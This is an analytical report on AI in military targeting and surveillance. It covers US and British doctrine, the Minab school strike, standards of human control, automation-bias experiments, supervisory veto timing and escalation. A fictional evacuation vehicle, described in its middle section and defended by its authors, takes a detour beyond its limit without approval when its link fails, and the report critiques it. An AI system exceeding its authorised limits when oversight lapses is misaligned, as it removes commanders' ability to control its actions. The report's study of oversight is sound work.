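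In April 2026, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at, without telling the public. Bloomberg disclosed the changes in June. The doctrine says humans currently initiate actions, but a new chapter predicts future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

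This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The risk depends on the action. Little harm is likely if software reassigns a drone and a person can call it back. But if software starts an attack, it goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, so a distracted or overloaded supervisor in effect approves it. Bloomberg's account doesn't specify which actions the chapter refers to.

The revision also contains a warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. According to an appendix, commanders are responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. The chapter describes unambiguous ethical guidelines as necessary but does not provide any.

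A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter discusses a possible future. But the meaning of the official's statement depends on which decisions count as critical. If nominating targets doesn't count, software could compile the entire target list and the statement would still be true.

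### British plans

Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. According to POST, the government announced £1 billion for it in 2025, promising a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. In its challenge book, which tells companies what the armed forces need, the Ministry of Defence asks for software that automatically identifies targets from all available sources and presents them to users.

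The same book requires humans to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". This is the one line meant to guarantee human control, but read literally, it leaves the decisions to the machine. The wording is probably a drafting mistake, because in the accompanying example human operators validate what the AI produces.

The British Army's part of this effort is Asgard. In January 2026, the ministry named 26 companies that had won four-year contracts to develop its decision software, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The government hopes Asgard will help make the armed forces ten times as lethal within ten years. Britain also gained access in August to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its systems on battlefield data, according to Cole and Wilkinson. Real wartime images should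 help with the problem of unfamiliar conditions, at least in places that look like Ukraine.

The British rule on human involvement covers only weapons, so it doesn't clearly apply to a network that proposes targets. The UK Defence Journal reports that Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to approve most strikes. These commanders would probably have less time and fewer specialists to consult than the ministers and senior officials who once followed individual operations.

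### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

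The Pentagon has its own investigation, and officials involved in it described a series of failures to Bloomberg without giving their names:

- The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
- Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged among the recommended targets for the first day.
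- The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
- Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.
- Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and the military had also decided not to involve these teams in planning.

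Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

There is no public evidence that a recognition program mistook the school for a military building. According to the officials, the wrong classification was in the records before Maven received it. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, also treated human error as the key factor. The later finding that staff relied too much on AI is consistent with this, because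 people can rely too much on software that works as intended. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Cole and Wilkinson go further, writing that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target. They may mean that the site appeared among Maven's recommendations, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI misread an image. Investigators have not publicly established that AI caused the strike, and the strongest evidence that it contributed comes from anonymous officials. The investigators' full report could clarify AI's role. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

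The failure resembles that of the adaptive planner that settles on one kind of threat and never reassesses that choice. Better observations of the school existed, but they could not change the entry the planners used.

### The five premises when the output is a target

Threats change, and the right decision depends on the latest observation. That is a reason to act quickly against a mobile launcher, but to check a building again before striking it. The site in Minab had changed over years, so someone with time to study a single recent satellite image would probably have prevented the strike.

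A human sometimes cannot decide in time, for instance when a launcher is about to drive into a tunnel, but there is usually enough time to decide on a building that staff listed days earlier. At Minab, people were short of time largely because their own government wanted so many targets hit at once. The same order could have allowed another day for checks, though this would have given Iran more time to prepare.

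Adaptive systems may find targets better than fixed rules do, but a no-strike list is useful because it is rigid. A sensible compromise is to let software remove a target on new evidence but require a person to add one. Opponents could exploit this by making a launcher look civilian, and some launchers would escape. The attacker would accept that loss to avoid killing people who have nothing to do with the launcher.

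The premise that the machine's errors do less harm than delay is the weakest here, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong target. It is much stronger for defence against incoming drones or missiles, where the target is a machine and delay may kill the people it is about to hit. Even so, in POST's example of drones approaching a British base, people at a headquarters confirm the threat before they order a jet to shoot the drones down.

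### Fewer mistakes per target, or more targets

Better surveillance could make strikes safer. The American doctrine describes a future role for AI in checking information by comparing data from several platforms. After Minab, several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for more automation, such as a program that checks proposed targets against public sites like Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. Such a program might well have flagged a school that operated openly. The function that Palantir added to Maven after the strike has already caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with it.

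Critics of the Asgard contracts told Computer Weekly that faster targeting will inevitably kill more civilians. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the concern is reasonable because mistakes can increase even when the error rate falls. Suppose staff choose 200 targets a day and 4 per cent are wrong, which makes 8 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, there are 20 mistakes a day. The error rate would have to fall to 0.8 per cent to bring that back to 8. One European general told Tollast and colleagues about wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day.

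The number of people available to check a target list doesn't grow with the list. If a civilian-harm specialist needs ten minutes for each target, one specialist would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, or almost a week without a break. A team of ten could finish in about 17 hours.

The Digital Targeting Web's core team has adopted the principle that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards add steps and therefore take time, even when software performs them. Each check does take time, although some can run alongside other work without delaying it. A computer can look up an address on a map in less than a second, but the person who has to decide what to do about a warning takes longer.

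The war in Iran can't show whether targeting software raises or lowers civilian deaths. The strikes killed more than 2,000 civilians, according to Tollast and colleagues, who find it hard to separate the effect of digital systems from the effect of cuts to civilian-protection staff. A fair test would compare civilian deaths, per strike and in total, with and without the software, but no such count is public for Maven.

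Both views can be right, since software can make each strike safer while the campaign as a whole kills more civilians. The result depends largely on whether commanders use the time they save to check more carefully or to strike more often. They could limit the increase in strikes by accepting no more nominations than their reviewers can examine. Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts could examine 720 nominations a day if each took ten minutes.

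## What a human supervisor can and cannot oversee

Officials use the term "human oversight" both for a reviewer who has ten minutes to examine a proposed target and the authority to reject it, and for someone who watches twelve drones with a finger near a stop button. The reviewer has real influence over what happens, while the person watching the drones may have almost none. Three standards are meant to specify more exactly what the human must know and be able to do.

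### Three standards of control

Campaigners mostly ask for *meaningful human control*. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines this broadly as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. It takes four common elements from earlier reviews of the term: operators have the training and information to make informed decisions; they can change or stop what the system does in time; testing has shown that the system behaves predictably; and somebody is accountable for it from design to retirement. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The United Nations expert group on these weapons now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

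The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgement". Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that Pentagon policy requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to check that their design allows for such judgement. The US government has said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by choosing where, when and why to use a system, and then leave the system alone after launch. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. The promise doesn't specify how much judgement, or at what point.

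*Control through commander's intent* comes from mission command, a style of military leadership that goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose and limits of a mission, and subordinates adapt when the orders no longer fit. When the subordinate is a machine, a person decides what it should achieve and what it may not do, and the machine chooses how to achieve it.

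None of the three has an agreed test. The table gives a reasonable reading of each, adapted to surveillance.

| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgement | Commander's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | What the system is doing now and why | How the system is likely to behave where it is going | What the machine can do and which limits it can keep |
| When the person must be able to act | During the mission, before an action takes effect | When a decision needs judgement, possibly only before launch | Before launch, and whenever the machine reaches a limit and can ask |
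| What counts as failing | Nobody can understand and stop an action in time | The commander launches a system without understanding its likely effects | The machine breaks a limit, or the orders left the limit unclear |

The same flight can meet one standard for human oversight and fail another. A patrol aircraft that loses its communications link immediately fails the test of meaningful human control, because nobody can see or stop what it does. It could still pass the American test if the commander understood how it would behave on its own. Under the commander's intent standard, the result depends on whether the aircraft's orders covered a lost link.

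Live control seems too strict for an unarmed aircraft choosing between two valleys, but the American standard is so flexible that it is hard to fail. An armed force could reasonably require live control over anything that might harm bystanders and rely on intent for routes and camera angles.

### A vehicle that goes beyond its limit

In a proposal published in April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues call for armed forces to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", their term for control through intent. They argue that constant supervision requires constant radio contact, which an opponent can jam or exploit. They illustrate the proposal with a fictional mission.

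A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle and explains the mission to it in ordinary speech. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the safest is slow and steep, and the third runs partly under trees. The commander picks the third and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above the normal range. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

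At first the vehicle stays within these limits. Its wheels raise more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and the vehicle reports this to the commander. Then it meets a fallen tree. The only suitable detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. Partway along it, the radio works again and the commander approves the detour. The soldier reaches the hospital, and the vehicle then reviews its mission.

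On a one-hour journey, the limit would allow three extra minutes, and the detour would add a little over four. Most people would forgive a human driver for that small overrun. But the order required the vehicle only to notify the commander, and did not specify whether it had to wait for an answer or what to do if it couldn't get one. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as unapproved at the time but defend it as serving the commander's larger purpose.

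### Discretion that grows when oversight ends

The vehicle therefore has the most discretion when nobody can check its decisions. An opponent can also choose when this happens. Soldiers who knew how the vehicle behaved could block the track, jam the radio and wait beside the only detour.

Late approval doesn't solve this. The commander might have had information the vehicle lacked, for instance that friendly engineers had mined the other track that morning. By the time the message arrived, the vehicle could already have been among the mines.

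The best reply is that a commander can set limits beforehand on what the vehicle may do if it loses its link. The order could have allowed a detour of up to 5 per cent at any time and up to 10 per cent if the vehicle couldn't reach anyone. Beyond that, the vehicle would have to stop under cover and keep calling. The 7 per cent detour would then have been the commander's own decision, made an hour in advance. Kate Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, modelled a similar idea on the instructions patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

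Limits set by a human supervisor work only if the machine can measure them. A vehicle can time its own journey, but it often can't tell whether anyone has detected it, so an order to report rising exposure may never take effect. Some limits also have to hold whatever happens. If the order to find radars can override the order to keep out of the border strip whenever the radio fails, the supervisor can't count on the vehicle to stay out.

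A machine may also be unable to understand an intent at all. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that autonomous systems cannot share situational awareness with people, partly because they cannot reason about what would have happened if things had been different. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2024. It still matters in practice because two parties can draw different conclusions from the same information.

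Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic, but their evidence is thin. A 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker gave a mixed answer on whether machines could follow a commander's intent, take mission orders, show disciplined initiative and share an understanding with people. Hepworth and colleagues changed all four answers to yes, with qualifications for the last two, based largely on a story they wrote themselves. They also admit that researchers have measured only the human side of shared understanding and have not defined the machine's side. Until researchers do, a commander can only give the vehicle many different orders in exercises and see what it does.

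### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

A working link helps only if the person at the other end notices errors and is willing to overrule them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, can be very strong. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 experiment, participants tried to pick a terrorist out of a group. Almost nobody chose person C unaided, but 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had chosen C.

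*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone missions, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

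When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. But they were students and members of the public, never learned whether they had been right, and could no longer check the images. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble a real military procedure.

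Future officers did better in a task where they could check the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in a nine-country survey in 2022.

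In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. This is encouraging, although the experiment can't show that military training caused the difference.

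The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. Whether trained users become safer or more vulnerable by responding to claims about testing depends on whether the claims are true.

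Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is doubtful because the study counted advice as followed only when people changed their answer. It therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Still, people do sometimes reject correct advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output.

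Experiments with the public may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result. Military analysts have a stake, but the reported overreliance on Maven before the Minab strike suggests that this doesn't always prevent the bias.

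Although the cadets and Holbrook's participants also differed in other ways, the contrast between them suggests that a drone should send the picture along with the label, so that its supervisor can check the label against the picture.

### Watching many craft at once

The number of craft one person can supervise depends on how often each needs a decision, as the earlier queueing example showed. In field tests for DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person supervised 100 ground and air robots, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations.

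A fixed limit on the number of craft would also fail to account for the effect of sudden changes in that number. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The first 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that changed in size by two at a time. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24, with jumps of up to 16.

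After a small decrease in the size of a drone swarm, viewers tended to report a higher workload than when the swarm had been that size all along. After a small increase, they tended to report a lower one. Larger changes did not produce this pattern, but they did affect performance. Viewers were less accurate when a swarm grew by eight drones than when its size stayed the same.

The participants were online volunteers doing a job that software could do, since a computer can easily notice a missing drone. The result is still a warning for surveillance in a contested environment. When jamming stops, several aircraft may reconnect at once, each with a backlog of detections and queries, and the supervisor's workload would suddenly jump.

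Better displays may help human supervisors. *FleetScape* (2026) tested a three-dimensional map, projected through a headset, with six experienced pilots who supervised up to 15 simulated drones on a building inspection. The map helped them keep track of the mission and made it clearer when they were flying a drone themselves and when software was. Six pilots are too few to establish how many drones one person can handle, and the study did not test supervision in combat.

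### Explanations and machine self-assessment

Another way to help supervisors is to have the machine estimate how well it will do. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, built such a system at the University of Colorado and the engineering company Draper. Their simulated drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of six sites as it could. Before take-off, the software simulated the mission 25 times. The supervisor chose a requirement, such as visiting at least three sites, and the software turned the results into a score:

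*score = (U − L) ÷ (U + L)*

*U* grows with the number of successful runs and how far they exceed the requirement, and *L* grows with the number of failed runs and how far they fall short. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the software could translate it into words from "very bad" to "very good".

In calm air, the drone visited three sites in almost every run, so its confidence rating for reaching three was "very good". In a wind of about 7 metres per second, it visited between none and four sites, averaging 2.5, and the rating fell to "fair".

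A supervisor who read the score, or the word attached to it, as a probability of success would be misled. Suppose the drone must reach three sites, and that out of 100 runs in wind, 10 reach four, 50 reach three, 25 reach two, 10 reach one and 5 reach none, which matches the published average and spread. A run that just meets the requirement adds 1 to *U*, and one that beats it by a site adds 2, so *U* is 70. A run that falls short adds 1 to *L* for each missing site, so *L* is 25 + 20 + 15, or 60. The score is 0.08, which means "fair", or roughly even odds, although the drone succeeds in 60 per cent of runs. The score is lower than that rate suggests because it also counts how far the other runs fall short.

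Twenty-five runs can also easily miss rare disasters. If a crash happens in 5 per cent of missions, there is a 28 per cent chance that none of the 25 runs includes one. The software can't warn of anything missing from its simulator either, and this simulator didn't include opponents.

No people took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether such reports improve trust. Conlon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which self-assessments from ground vehicles helped supervisors decide which tasks to assign and which to refuse. Helping supervisors refuse tasks the machine would fail is a better goal than making them trust it more.

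Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that were too simple or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that made users check the output worked better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, which reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In their own study, however, participants answered before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. Answering first is evidently not enough when people have no evidence to recheck.

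### How long a veto takes

A supervisor on the loop has only a veto, so the action goes ahead if the answer is late. A veto arrives in time only if

*report delay + time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + command delay + time to stop ≤ time until the harm*

If an aircraft flying at 40 metres per second turns by mistake towards a border 3 kilometres away, it will cross in 75 seconds. Its position takes 2 seconds to reach the supervisor, who is watching other aircraft and takes another 15 seconds to notice the turn. The supervisor then needs 20 seconds to work out that the turn is an error rather than a detour around bad weather, and 5 to decide what to do. The command takes 2 seconds to reach the aircraft, which takes 10 to turn away. The total is 54 seconds, so the veto succeeds with 21 seconds to spare.

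The total time varies from case to case. If it follows a bell curve with an average of 54 seconds and a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the veto comes too late about 8 per cent of the time. If the border were 2.4 kilometres away, the veto would come too late about 34 per cent of the time, even though the average time would still be short enough.

To stop a wrong turn, a supervisor must notice it, be willing to overrule the software, and act in time. Suppose the supervisor notices 80 per cent of wrong turns, is willing to overrule the software in 60 per cent of those cases, and acts in time in 92 per cent of the cases that remain. This stops about 44 per cent of wrong turns. More than half would get through, even though official documents would describe the human as on the loop.

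Some actions happen too fast for any supervisor to stop. A radar gives away the aircraft's position within moments of starting to transmit. If the system sends a wrong label to a gun crew that fires 30 seconds later, the crew will fire before the supervisor in the example can notice and understand the mistake. These actions need approval or a rule beforehand. A veto works for slower actions, such as following a vehicle for ten minutes, and turning a camera hardly needs one.

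Machine self-assessments could help the supervisor understand faster, but they take time to produce. Conlon and colleagues' software needed about 47 seconds on a laptop to simulate a 60-second mission 25 times. A ground robot can stop while its supervisor thinks, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and circling within range of a radar is dangerous.

Designers could give the supervisor time to object by having the aircraft announce a planned change and wait, say, 60 seconds before making it. This slows the mission, and a supervisor's silence might mean either consent or a broken link. The software should therefore count silence as consent only if it has received confirmation that the message reached the supervisor's screen.

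A supervisor's right to stop an action is nominal if they could rarely use it successfully, even with a working communications link. An armed force can't tell whether this has happened from a record without vetoes, because the machine may have been right every time or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention. It can find out by inserting deliberate errors during exercises and counting how many of those errors supervisors stop before the deadline. This test would be particularly useful before the US military adopts systems in which AI starts actions while a human monitors them.

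### Before, during and after a mission

| When | Means of control | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Area, time limit, permitted actions, conditions for turning back | Works if the craft can measure the limit itself |
| During | Approving, redirecting, stopping | Doesn't work |
| After | Logs, review, new orders or software | Works if the log survives, but too late for that mission |

Only controls set before the mission can prevent harm while the link is down. Limits on time and fuel still work under jamming because the aircraft needs only a clock and a fuel gauge to follow them. To follow a limit on area, it must know where it is, and opponents often jam satellite navigation along with the radio. If its estimate of its position then drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, it could be a kilometre off after 50 kilometres. Its orders should therefore make it stay farther inside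 the border of its permitted area the longer it flies without a reliable fix.

A small separate program could block any command that would break a limit, so that an error in the planning software doesn't disable the limit. Engineers can test this program much more thoroughly than a neural network.

Settings chosen before a mission can matter more than supervision during it. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to check each name Lavender produced. Kahn and colleagues think that this is probably wrong and that the important choice was the level of confidence commanders accepted. If they are right, giving operators more time would have addressed the smaller problem.

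Reviewing a mission afterwards can improve the next one, but the log may be lost if the aircraft crashes or blows itself up. A useful log records what the software detected, the probabilities it assigned, the options it rejected and the moment the link failed. Somebody independent should read it, because software that misjudged a risk during a mission may well misjudge it again in review. In the story of the wounded soldier, the vehicle reviewed its own mission. Reviewers also tend to forgive a decision that ended well. They should ask whether the detour was reasonable given the information the vehicle had at the fallen tree, regardless of whether the soldier survived.

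Nobody can read every log from a large fleet. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one error. A sample of about 300 would raise that to 95 per cent.

For the patrol over the hills, the orders might let the aircraft search any valley on its own side of the border strip and require it to turn for home after 15 minutes without contact. An opponent who learned of the time limit could end the search by jamming the link for 15 minutes. The commander might accept a longer unsupervised flight to prevent that. The border rule should stay as it is, because reviewing the log can't undo a crossing that the neighbouring country has already seen on its radar.

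## How autonomous surveillance can start or worsen a crisis

An aircraft that strays over a border may do no physical damage, but the neighbouring country has to decide what the crossing means. If it shoots the aircraft down, the other side has to decide how to respond. Such a dispute escalates when it grows in intensity or scope. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) distinguishes vertical escalation, such as moving from protests to air strikes, from horizontal escalation, which spreads the dispute to new areas.

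A crisis is stable if neither side thinks it would gain by attacking first. Suppose a government rates the harm from starting a war at 80 points and the harm from suffering a surprise attack at 100. It should strike first only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent. If the opponent's surveillance improves, so that a surprise attack would destroy more of the government's forces and the harm would rise to 160 points, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. Surveillance can therefore make a crisis less stable by making an attack seem more likely or by making it more damaging.

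Autonomous surveillance could start or worsen a crisis in four ways:

- A system gives a false warning and somebody acts on it.
- A craft enters foreign territory by its own choice.
- Two sides' systems react to each other faster than leaders can follow.
- A system tracks mobile missiles or submarines so well that a nuclear power fears a first strike.

*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes accidental escalation, which begins with an unplanned event, from inadvertent escalation, in which a planned action provokes an unexpected reaction. A drone that crosses a border because its navigation fails could cause accidental escalation. If a drone follows a lorry as ordered and the lorry turns out to be carrying a nuclear missile, the result could be inadvertent escalation.

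Three incidents often come up in this debate: a Soviet false alarm in 1983, Iran's shooting down of an American drone in 2019 and a collision over the Black Sea in 2023. They show how governments and officers handle doubtful warnings and lost drones, although people made the decisions that mattered and machine autonomy caused none of the incidents.

### False warnings

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were 20 minutes from Soviet territory. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and he did not report the alarm to his superiors. The political scientist Nathan Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported it, according to a summary of Orlando's article in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and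 Horowitz, 2025) says only that they could have.

The warning system could not launch anything. It produced a false report, which a person disbelieved because he knew something about war that the system did not take into account. Suppose an officer thinks an alarm is as likely to be real as false. If one real first strike in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms show so few, the chance of a real attack falls to about 2 per cent. The officer can work this out only if the screen shows the number of missiles, and a display that read only "attack, high confidence" would hide this number, the best evidence that the alarm was false.

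Requiring high confidence would not have prevented a false alarm in 1960. On 5 October that year, a radar station in Greenland mistook the Moon rising over Norway for a Soviet missile attack. It warned the North American air defence command of the attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, RTVI reports.

Selective data can also produce a false warning, even when every sensor works. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. An autonomous aircraft could create a similar bias if its designers rewarded it for finding signs of an attack, because it would photograph busy airfields far more often than quiet ones.

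Supporters of AI in early warning argue that better software might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that developers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on, and the next officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine.

### Incidents at the border

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump wrote the next day that he had called off a strike because it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Restraint was evidently easier because the aircraft had no crew, but the planned strike shows that it was not guaranteed.

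On 14 March 2023, a crewed Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of a remotely piloted American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then struck it. The drone crashed in international waters. The fighter's manoeuvres would have violated a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried people, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). The collision suggests that pilots may treat drones more roughly than crewed aircraft, and that existing rules allow this. CNAS doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision, because a state can break an agreement whenever it wants.

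If an autonomous drone crossed a border without orders, its owner could say so, but the neighbouring country would have little reason to believe this. CNAS notes that outsiders cannot readily verify whether a craft is autonomous or remotely controlled, so a government could also send a drone across deliberately and blame the software. A log might support an honest explanation, but the owner could have altered it, and sharing it would reveal how the drone makes decisions.

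### How people respond to losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg tested whether the loss of a drone provokes less retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three a similar aircraft with four people on board.

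All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike whether or not a crew was lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. The drone teams preferred measures such as protests, sanctions or fighter escorts for later flights, and some joked about the loss. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot had been rescued.

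Real incidents show the same difference in how states respond to losing drones and crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

People are more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) surveyed 259 Americans about a territorial dispute, asking half about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

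| Action | Support if a drone | Support if a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next one the other side sends | 23% | 64% |

Treating these shares as probabilities gives a crude estimate of the trade-off. A drone flight would lead to a shooting and then retaliation 17 per cent of the time (0.72 × 0.23), and a crewed flight 29 per cent of the time. A country that flew 74 per cent more missions because it was risking only drones would face as many retaliations as it would with crewed aircraft. Military experience made people more willing to retaliate for a drone. Among 263 Indian respondents, the difference between losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft was not statistically significant.

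All these experiments compare uncrewed aircraft with crewed ones, so they do not show how people would respond if a drone had chosen its own route. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) quotes Lin-Greenberg as calling the effect of greater autonomy an unanswered question.

### Systems that react to each other

Suppose two countries use software to send drones to their shared border, and each program sends 20 per cent more than it detects on the other side. If one country begins with 10 drones, the tenth response will be 62 drones. At two minutes per response, this takes 20 minutes, perhaps before either country's leader has been briefed. But if one side sends 30 per cent fewer than it detects, the tenth response will be about 4 drones, even though the other program hasn't changed. One country can therefore stop the spiral without an agreement, provided it accepts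 being outnumbered for a while.

People usually compare the risk of autonomous surveillance starting or worsening a crisis to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, although the market later recovered.

The best-known attempt to study such reactions between armed forces is a war game in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States and its allies in a future conflict in which both sides used many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, describes the main moves:

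1. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
2. China extended the blockade with submarines and drones, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
3. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
4. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
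5. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. It considered escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, and least likely when those roles are reversed.

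The moves are a better example of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans did not know what the lone destroyer meant, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk. The game also shows a limit that Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, which is that repeated attacks on drones can eventually provoke a deadly response. A single game can show that such a sequence is plausible, but not how likely it is.

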